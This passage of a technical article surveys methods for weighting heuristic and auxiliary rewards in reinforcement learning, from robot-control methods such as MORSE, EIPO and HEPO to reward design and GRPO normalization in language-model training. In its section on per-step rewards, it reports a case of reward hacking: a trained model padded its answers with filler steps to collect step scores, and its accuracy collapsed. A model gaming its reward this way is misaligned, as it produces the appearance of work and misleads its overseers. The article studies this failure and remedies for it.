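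The main experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks with two to nine heuristics each, and eight runs per method. Xie and colleagues compared MORSE with a version that uses only its gradient, which they treat as equivalent to BARFI, and with PPO using weights that a human expert had tuned. They published learning curves but no table of scores. MORSE did better than the gradient-only version and about as well as PPO with the expert's weights. On three of the robots, they also allowed weights between $-1$ and 1 instead of between 0 and 1. The gradient-only version then did much worse, while MORSE's performance stayed stable.

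The comparison with the expert depends on how the researchers defined success. On those three robots, they trained a policy with the expert's weights and set the success thresholds so that this policy succeeded in more than 90 percent of episodes. This favours the expert's weights, so matching them is a good result for MORSE. But it also means that someone had solved each task before MORSE began, which would not be true of a new task.

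MORSE does its whole search within one training run, which took less than an hour and a half on a single graphics card. For the cheetah task, a run of 20 million steps allows about 48 chances to jump to new weights, one roughly every 410,000 steps. If the interval is too short, the program discards promising weights before the policy has adapted to them, but if it is too long, the program tries too few weight settings.

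Xie and colleagues also checked whether the final blends were good rewards to learn from. They took the weights from eight runs on a simulated quadcopter and trained new policies from scratch, this time with random variations in mass and starting position. These policies did about as well as policies trained on the expert's reward.

### How a constraint becomes a weight

The other approach starts with the naive sum and adds a condition. The policy must do at least as well on the task as a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

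$$\max_\pi\;J(\pi)+J_{\text{aux}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)\ge J(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

As before, $J$ is the return on the primary reward and $J_{\text{aux}}$ the return on the heuristic. A standard way to handle such a condition is to add it to the objective with a multiplier $\alpha\ge0$, which gives the Lagrangian

$$L(\pi,\alpha)=J(\pi)+J_{\text{aux}}(\pi)+\alpha\left[J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})\right].$$

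The policy tries to make $L$ large, while the program adjusts $\alpha$ to make it small. Collecting the terms in $J(\pi)$ gives

$$L(\pi,\alpha)=(1+\alpha)\,J(\pi)+J_{\text{aux}}(\pi)-\alpha\,J(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The last term does not depend on $\pi$, so the policy trains on the reward $(1+\alpha)\,r_p+r_{\text{aux}}$, where the multiplier $\alpha$ adds extra weight to the primary reward.

The derivative of $L$ with respect to $\alpha$ is $J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. A descent step of size $\eta$ is therefore

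$$\alpha\leftarrow\max\left(0,\;\alpha-\eta\left[J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})\right]\right).$$

The weight on the primary reward rises while the policy scores below the reference and falls while it scores above. The update uses only the difference between the two scores, so it requires no Hessian or derivative of the training process.

On the five-by-five grid with $\gamma=0.99$, a bonus for entering the centre is safe up to about 1.95 when the goal is worth 100. A bonus of 50 therefore becomes safe once $1+\alpha$ exceeds $50/1.95$, or about 25.6. Suppose the reference policy goes straight to the goal and scores 93, while the main policy loops around the centre and scores zero. With $\eta=0.01$, $\alpha$ rises by 0.93 per update and passes the threshold after 27 updates, after which the best policy under the blend goes to the goal.

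The heuristic's weight relative to the primary reward is $1/(1+\alpha)$. This weight can shrink toward zero but never become negative, so the method can learn to ignore a misleading heuristic but cannot make it helpful by reversing its sign.

### A reference trained on the task alone

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach in a method called EIPO. EIPO would ideally require the policy to earn as much task reward as the best possible policy. That amount is unknown, so EIPO trains a reference policy on the task reward alone.

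The auxiliary reward in the EIPO experiments is an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, computed with random network distillation, which here measures how unfamiliar a game screen is. Such a bonus can distract the agent. In a small navigation task, the goal was at the top of a map and dots appeared in random places along a corridor at the bottom. The changing dots kept looking new, so an agent trained on the task reward plus the bonus did worse than one trained on the task reward alone. EIPO did better than both.

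EIPO trains its two policies in alternating stages. In each stage, one policy plays and the other receives the main update. EIPO switches stages when the objective stops improving. Each policy learns from the other's episodes, which saves data but relies on the two policies staying similar.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. They measured the probability of improvement, the chance that a run of one method beats a run of another on the same game by any margin. With a single fixed weight for all games, the bonus beat PPO without a bonus 49 percent of the time. EIPO beat PPO without a bonus 65 percent of the time and beat a bonus that faded on a fixed schedule 59 percent of the time.

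They then tried several fixed weights on each of a few games, and EIPO still did better overall than the tuned bonus. This suggests that the best weight changes during training. In most games $\alpha$ rose during training, but in some it fell.

EIPO helped mainly by preventing the bonus from doing harm. In the games where the bonus already helped, EIPO had an average normalized score of 436, compared with 427 for a fixed bonus with normalized task rewards. The confidence interval for EIPO ran from 109 to 875, so this difference is little evidence of an improvement. EIPO's gains were also less consistent when it used another kind of exploration bonus. Chen and colleagues suggest that the method might work for other auxiliary rewards, but they did not test it on human-written heuristics.

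### A reference trained on the heuristic alone

HEPO, the method in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, trains its reference policy only on the heuristic. On many robot tasks the primary reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so a policy trained on it may learn very little, while a carefully engineered heuristic produces a much better policy to compare against.

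In each round, the main policy and the reference policy each play half of the episodes. Both policies then learn from all the episodes, with a correction for which policy chose the actions. HEPO therefore needs no more episodes than ordinary PPO, but it has to store and train two policies.

In tests on 29 robot tasks with five runs each, HEPO beat PPO trained on the heuristic alone 62 percent of the time. The sum of the two rewards did slightly worse than the heuristic alone, although its weight was tuned on only three of the tasks. EIPO and HuRL did better than training on the task reward but no better than the heuristic.

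Potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone, and the researchers conclude that its guarantee rarely holds in practice. But they used the heuristic reward as the potential, and some of the benchmark heuristics penalize the robot's actions. In those cases the potential depends on actions as well as states, and extending it to actions this directly can reverse the heuristic's advice about them. The result is therefore weak evidence against potentials that depend only on the state.

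Another experiment used heuristic rewards from people who had little time to refine them. Twelve graduate students with varying experience each wrote a reward for training a robot arm to open a cabinet. One group developed their rewards using PPO and the other using HEPO, so that the rewards would not all suit the same algorithm. The researchers then trained both algorithms on all twelve rewards.

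HEPO scored significantly higher than PPO on nine of them. Averaged over the middle half of the runs, HEPO scored 0.94 and PPO scored 0.44, while HuRL and potential-based shaping both scored 0.00. A score of 1 equals PPO's score with the benchmark's own heuristic, so HEPO with hasty rewards did nearly as well as PPO with an engineered one.

In this test, PPO trained only on the students' heuristics, while HEPO also received the task reward. The published comparison does not include a plain sum of the two rewards, so some of HEPO's advantage may come from the extra reward rather than the constraint. A separate test on three benchmark tasks supports the constraint more directly. When the researchers varied the heuristic's weight, the plain sum's performance changed a lot, while HEPO did well across a wide range of weights.

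### When the reference policy is poor

The constraint protects the agent only to the extent that the reference policy can do the task. Two of the students gave the distance term the wrong sign, so their heuristics rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. A policy trained on such a heuristic will probably never open the cabinet and will score zero. Every policy then meets the constraint, so nothing raises $\alpha$ and HEPO trains on the naive sum. Across the twelve rewards, HEPO's scores correlated at 0.9 with those of the heuristic-only policy.

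The centre bonus on the grid would cause the same failure. HEPO's reference policy would loop around the centre and never reach the goal, so the main policy could do the same without violating the constraint. EIPO's reference policy is trained without the bonus, so EIPO could correct the looping once that policy found the goal.

But EIPO has the same weakness when the task reward is too rare for its reference to learn from. When the HEPO researchers replaced their reference with one trained only on the task reward, performance on three robot tasks dropped, sometimes below that of the heuristic alone. HEPO also outperformed EIPO on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent without an exploration bonus rarely scores, though the two methods also differ in how they collect episodes.

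The two-action problem with the misleading bonus shows how much the choice of reference can matter. Every policy has the same entropy term as before.

| Method | Reference takes the good action | Final $\alpha$ | Main policy takes the good action |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Naive sum | No reference | 0 | 27% |
| Heuristic-only reference, as in HEPO | 12% | 0 | 27% |
| Task-only reference, as in EIPO | 73% | 2 | 73% |
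| Gradient-based weight, after four steps | No reference | Not used | 90% |

With the heuristic-only reference, the naive sum already satisfies the constraint, so nothing changes. With the task-only reference, $\alpha$ rises only until the main policy matches the reference. A gradient-based weight can go further because it can become negative.

These calculations assume that training converges. In practice both policies keep changing, so the main policy may violate the constraint for long stretches. The HEPO paper contains no proof that its method converges to the best policy. BARFI's similar guarantee holds only if its outer loop finds the best blend.

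The constraint also adjusts only one number, $\alpha$. If a student's reward combines a distance term with the wrong sign and several sensible terms, $\alpha$ weakens all of them together, whereas MORSE can lower the weight of the distance term and keep the rest. MORSE can also recover when no policy has yet succeeded, because a success rate of zero makes a jump certain once progress stops. Neither a gradient nor a constraint has any scores to use in that situation. However, MORSE's experiments do not include a constrained method and HEPO's do not include gradient-based weights, so nobody has yet measured how much these differences matter on the same tasks.

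## Auxiliary rewards in the training of language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When reinforcement learning trains the model to solve problems, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the episode ends when the answer is finished. The primary reward is often a single number, such as 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. An answer can run to thousands of tokens, and one with a mistake only in its last line gets the same 0 as nonsense.

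Designers add rewards for following a required format, for staying under a length limit or for individual reasoning steps. They usually just add these to the task reward. According to *SmartThinker* (2026), most methods that train models to reason more briefly add a length reward, multiplied by a fixed weight, to the accuracy reward.

### Paying for each step

Suppose a correct final answer earns 1 and each step that a scoring model rates as sound earns 0.2. A correct answer with three sound steps earns 1.6, while a wrong answer with ten earns 2.0. Sound steps are easy to add, since restating the question counts as one. As with the centre bonus on the grid, the problem is that the language model controls how often it collects the reward. Reducing the bonus only increases the padding required. At 0.01 per step, a wrong answer needs 104 sound steps to beat the correct three-step one.

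Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) report a case of this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 5, and each step earned a score between 0 and 1 from a process reward model, a second network trained to judge single steps. To label the training data for this network, they had a larger model finish the solution eight times from each step, and counted the step as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. A step that adds nothing can easily pass this test if the steps before it were good.

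The trained model wrote longer and longer answers with many short, useless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one published example, the network scored these steps at only 0.12 to 0.20. But no score is below zero, so every extra step still added to the total reward, and about 33 steps at 0.15 add as much as a correct answer. The total for that example was 146, which takes at least 140 steps.

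The table gives the share of problems in the MATH test set that the model solved after training with each reward.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Correctness alone | 30.6% |
| Correctness and a learned score for the whole answer | 30.6% |
| Correctness and step scores | 11.2% |
| Correctness and clipped step scores | 30.3% |
| Correctness and differences between step scores | 30.7% |
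| Correctness, clipping and differences | 31.4% |

The figure for plain step scores comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because accuracy fell later. The learned score for the whole answer estimates whether the answer is correct. It made no difference, probably because the program could already check correctness exactly.

Clipping subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step with a score of 0.97 receives a reward of 0, and a filler step with a score of 0.12 receives −0.78. Since no step can add reward, the model can't increase its total by padding a solution with extra steps.

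### Rewarding differences between scores

The other remedy, which Gao and colleagues call Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets only the verdict on the answer. If $c_k$ is the score of step $k$ in a solution of $K$ steps, the step rewards from step $k$ onward add up to

$$(c_k-c_{k+1})+(c_{k+1}-c_{k+2})+\dots+c_{K-1}=c_k.$$

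The whole solution therefore earns the first step's score plus the verdict, however many steps it has. In the earlier example with 0.2 per sound step, padding no longer changes the total reward. The last column shows a potential that equals the latest step's score and is zero at the start and the end.

| Answer | Bonus per step | Delta | Potential |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct, 3 steps | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
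| Wrong, 10 steps | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Correct, 10 steps | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Delta extends potential-based shaping directly to actions but reverses the potential's sign. With the usual sign, shaping subtracted the advice from each action's return, which led the CartPole agent to drop the pole. With the sign reversed, the return from each step is the task reward plus that step's own score, so training favours steps with high scores.

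Training still depends on the scorer's accuracy. Suppose a routine step scores 0.2 and leads to a correct answer half the time, while an unusual step scores zero by mistake and leads to one 60 percent of the time. Their expected returns are 0.7 and 0.6, so the update favours the worse step. Delta also doesn't discourage padding, since the ten-step answer earns the same reward as the three-step one.

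Both remedies clearly prevent the collapse to 11 percent, but the evidence that adding step scores works better than rewarding correctness alone is weaker. The best version solved 43 more of the 5,000 test problems, a difference that could be due to chance. Gao and colleagues' results across six models with up to 7 billion parameters are somewhat more convincing, because every measure improved except one model's accuracy when it always chose the most likely token.

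*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) has since applied true potential-based shaping to conversations. Each turn receives the change in a potential, and the last turn receives the outcome minus the reward already given, so the total for a conversation is the same as without shaping.

Another option is to reward good steps only when the final answer is right. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives $-1$ for an invalid format, 0 for a wrong outcome, and 1 plus a bounded bonus for the reasoning when the outcome is right. A wrong answer can then never score higher than a correct one, however good its steps look. But a model that never reaches a correct answer gets no reward for good steps, although it needs that guidance most.

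### Spreading one score over the tokens

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model scores the finished answer. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides that score among the tokens instead of adding a new heuristic. Reward models usually contain an attention mechanism, which weights each token by how much the network uses it to compute the score. The method multiplies the score by each token's attention weight to get that token's reward. If the score is 2 and four tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, their rewards are 0.2, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.2.

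Chan and colleagues write these rewards as potential-based shaping to prove that the best policy stays the same. Their potential is the final score times the share of attention on the tokens so far. However, the original theorem assumes a fixed potential over states, and this one changes with the policy because the final score depends on tokens the model has not written yet. The conclusion still holds for a simpler reason. The attention weights sum to 1 and there is no discounting, so the rewards for any answer add up to its original score, which leaves the comparison between any two answers unchanged.

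Spreading the final reward over the tokens changes how much credit each token gets. Suppose the last word of a review turns a score of 2 into $-2$ and has an attention weight of 0.1 in both cases. With a single final reward, the return that REINFORCE uses for that word differs by 4 between the two choices. With the spread reward, it differs by only 0.4, because the rest is assigned to earlier tokens. The method thus works best when the reward model attends most to the tokens that determine the score.

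The table compares the average rewards during training for three tasks.

| Task | One final score | Spread evenly | Spread by attention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

For film reviews, attention-based spreading matched the best reward from ordinary training in fewer than half as many steps. For summaries, the two methods' confidence intervals overlap. In dialogue, spreading the score evenly gave most of the improvement, although an even spread contains no information about which tokens matter. When Chan and colleagues forced the model to write longer reviews, ordinary training often collapsed, while both kinds of spreading remained stable. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having some reward at every token.

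Attention weights are never negative, so a bad passage in a good answer still gets a positive reward. *SCAR* (2025) calls attention a heuristic proxy for importance and replaces it with Shapley values from cooperative game theory. A passage's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that passage is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the passages. It can be negative, so a harmful passage can be penalized.

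### How group normalization cancels the designer's weight

Many recent projects use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead of PPO. GRPO has no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each one an advantage, which says how strongly to make that answer more or less likely:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards puts all groups on the same scale, but it can also undo the weight a designer has chosen.

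Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the designer adds a length penalty of 0.01 per thousand tokens. The table shows a group of four answers, first with all correct and then with the longest one wrong.

| Length in tokens | Reward, all correct | Advantage | Reward, longest wrong | Advantage |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 400 | 0.996 | 1.16 | 0.996 | 0.502 |
| 500 | 0.995 | 0.39 | 0.995 | 0.500 |
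| 600 | 0.994 | $-0.39$ | 0.994 | 0.498 |
| 700 | 0.993 | $-1.16$ | $-0.007$ | $-1.500$ |

In the second group, the penalty works as the designer intended. A correct answer has an advantage about 2 higher than the wrong one, and saving 100 tokens adds only 0.002. In the first group, only length affects the advantages. The shortest answer has an advantage 2.32 higher than the longest, so saving 300 tokens raises the advantage more than being correct does in the second group.

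Reducing the penalty would not help. If the weight is $\lambda$ and answer $i$ has auxiliary reward $b_i$, every reward in an all-correct group is $1+\lambda b_i$. The mean is $1+\lambda\bar b$ and the spread is $\lambda s_b$, where $\bar b$ and $s_b$ are the mean and spread of the auxiliary rewards. The advantage is then

$$A_i=\frac{\lambda(b_i-\bar b)}{\lambda s_b}=\frac{b_i-\bar b}{s_b},$$

and $\lambda$ has disappeared. Programs add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the weight matters again only when $\lambda s_b$ is about as small as that constant. *APR* (2026) describes this effect for length penalties, and *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives it for auxiliary rewards in general.

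As the model improves, more groups contain only correct answers, so the auxiliary reward determines more of the updates. It also determines the update when every answer in a group is wrong. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, the main reward is agreement with the majority answer, so a unanimous group may be wrong, in which case the auxiliary reward only ranks wrong answers against each other.

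*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) studies length penalties on wrong answers. As the lengths become more similar, the advantage per token of difference grows without limit, so one extra token can matter as much as a thousand. The paper argues that the advantages themselves grow without limit, but this cannot be true, since with two answers of different lengths they are always 0.71 and $-0.71$. The paper proposes penalizing length only in correct answers, which makes all the advantages zero when every answer is wrong.

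This amplification is most harmful when the small differences are noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in the normalized update has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the group's rewards. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) describes a weak model that at first could earn only rewards of 0 or 0.1, well below the reward for a correct answer. Normalization made its advantages up to 20 times larger, its answers became much longer, and its training reward stalled.

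### Dividing by something else

The simplest remedy is to stop dividing by the spread. The advantages in the all-correct group then range from 0.0015 to $-0.0015$, as small as the designer wanted. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that this improved both the quality and the variety of a model's answers when the rewards were dense and noisy, but had little effect when they were sparse and exact.

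*TRiMS* (2026) divides by the spread of the whole batch, which contains many groups. If that spread is 0.4, the largest advantage in the all-correct group falls from 1.16 to 0.004. *APR* adopts a stricter remedy from a method called DAPO and trains only on groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers. This removes the problem, but the model then learns nothing about length from the questions it always gets right.

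Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, instead normalize each reward separately within the group and only then apply the weights:

$$A_i=w_1A_{1,i}+w_2A_{2,i}+\dots$$

A last step rescales the results across the batch. If the length reward in the example has a weight of 0.01, its largest contribution before that last step is 0.0116, so the weight is effective again. The main reason for the change was a related loss of information in GRPO. With two rewards of 0 or 1 and two answers per group, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the better answer's total reward is higher by 1 or by 2. GDPO gives a larger advantage when the difference is 2.

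The first test compared GDPO with GRPO on a task where a model had to call software tools correctly and follow a required format, with five runs per method. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, GDPO averaged 32.8 percent accuracy with 80.7 percent of answers in the correct format, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 percent for GRPO. When GRPO was run without dividing by the spread of the rewards, no answers had the correct format. A likely reason is that the correctness reward ranged from $-3$ to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. In a group whose answers are all equally correct, dividing by the spread turns a small difference in format into a full-sized update. The amplification that cancels a designer's weight can therefore also be necessary for the model to learn a minor reward.

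GDPO is a fixed rescaling rule with no outer loop, and the designer still has to choose the reward weights. Choosing them proved difficult in a test on mathematics problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5, the share of answers over the limit barely changed with either GRPO or GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Cancellation cannot explain this for GDPO, and Liu and colleagues attribute it to the length reward being much easier to earn. *RL-Struct* (2025) similarly found that a model learned the easier reward for valid structure before the harder one for correct content.

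Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. The table shows results on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, for a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length reward for any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length reward for any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward for correct answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
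| GDPO, length reward for correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last version improved accuracy over the original model. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points and the differences in accuracy are uncertain. The drop in long answers is too large to be chance. Other researchers have adopted GDPO. For example, *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train models that search for information.

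### Weights that change during training

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, adjust the weights as the model learns. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with separate rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. Their gradient-based method computes the policy gradient $g_i$ for each reward and scores the reward by

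$$I_i=g_i\cdot\sum_k g_k.$$

It multiplies each weight by an exponential of this score and rescales the weights to sum to 1. A reward gains weight if its gradient is large or aligned with those of the other rewards.

This rule resembles the one-step meta-gradient, but it only rescales the rewards and is not a true outer loop. It compares each reward's gradient with the sum of all the rewards' gradients, including its own, whereas the meta-gradient compares a heuristic's gradient with the primary reward's alone. Suppose the accuracy gradient is $(1,0)$ and two auxiliary rewards both have the gradient $(-0.6,0.8)$, which partly opposes it. The sum is $(-0.2,1.6)$, so accuracy scores $-0.2$ and each auxiliary reward scores 1.4. The rule therefore shifts weight from accuracy to the two heuristics that work against it, whereas the meta-gradient would lower their weights.

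In the experiments, the rule quickly cut the weight on brevity to about 0.2 and moved most of the difference to accuracy. With GRPO, the method averaged 83.6 percent accuracy, 650 tokens per answer and a clarity score of 0.980 over the best trade-offs from each run. The fixed weights that favoured accuracy gave the same accuracy with 831 tokens and a clarity score of 0.948. But elsewhere in the paper, under different training settings, fixed weights that favoured brevity and clarity gave 83.7 percent accuracy, 650 tokens and a clarity score of 0.970. The training settings may therefore matter about as much as adapting the weights.

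Their second method keeps the designer's weights and multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the latest model has found a better trade-off on a validation set. Like an outer loop, the method uses results from outside the training data, but it never changes the balance between the rewards. With GRPO it should have no effect if the program divides by the group's standard deviation, as is usual, because a factor shared by every answer cancels just as $\lambda$ did. Lu and colleagues nevertheless report differences under GRPO, such as 619 tokens instead of 701 with one set of weights and 731 instead of 650 with another. These differences may only reflect variation between runs.

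### Outer loops that weight data

Some language-model training does use a true outer loop, but to weight data rather than rewards. *MetaOPD* (2026) trains a small model to imitate a larger one on text the small model has written, and learns a weight for each token. The program makes a trial update, measures the loss on validation data, changes the token weights to reduce that loss, and then makes the real update. This is the one-step method with validation loss in place of the primary return.

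*Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) learns weights for synthetic training conversations. It needs a second policy to track the inner optimum, but this adds little memory because the two policies share one copy of the language model and differ only in small output layers. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) weights the datasets used to train a reward model and evaluates the result on several validation sets. PARL and the Hessian-free method also have outer loops, but they learn a reward from comparisons instead of weighting a designer's heuristics.

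As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a version of BARFI for language models, which would use an outer gradient to set the weights of format, length or step rewards by their effect on correctness. One obstacle is the amount of compute required. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) includes reward weights among the settings that an outer problem should optimize, but warns that ordinary search methods could need too much compute. A one-step gradient would need less. Lu and colleagues already compute a separate gradient for each reward and compare it with the sum. They could instead compare it with the accuracy gradient on fresh problems.

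Group normalization would also interfere with learning $\lambda$. When every answer in a group is correct, the advantages do not depend on $\lambda$, so the derivative of the group's update with respect to $\lambda$ is zero. The outer loop would then get no signal from these groups to lower the weight of the length reward, even if training on them with that reward were making the model less accurate. To avoid this, the method would have to apply the weights after normalizing, as GDPO does, or divide by the spread of the whole batch.
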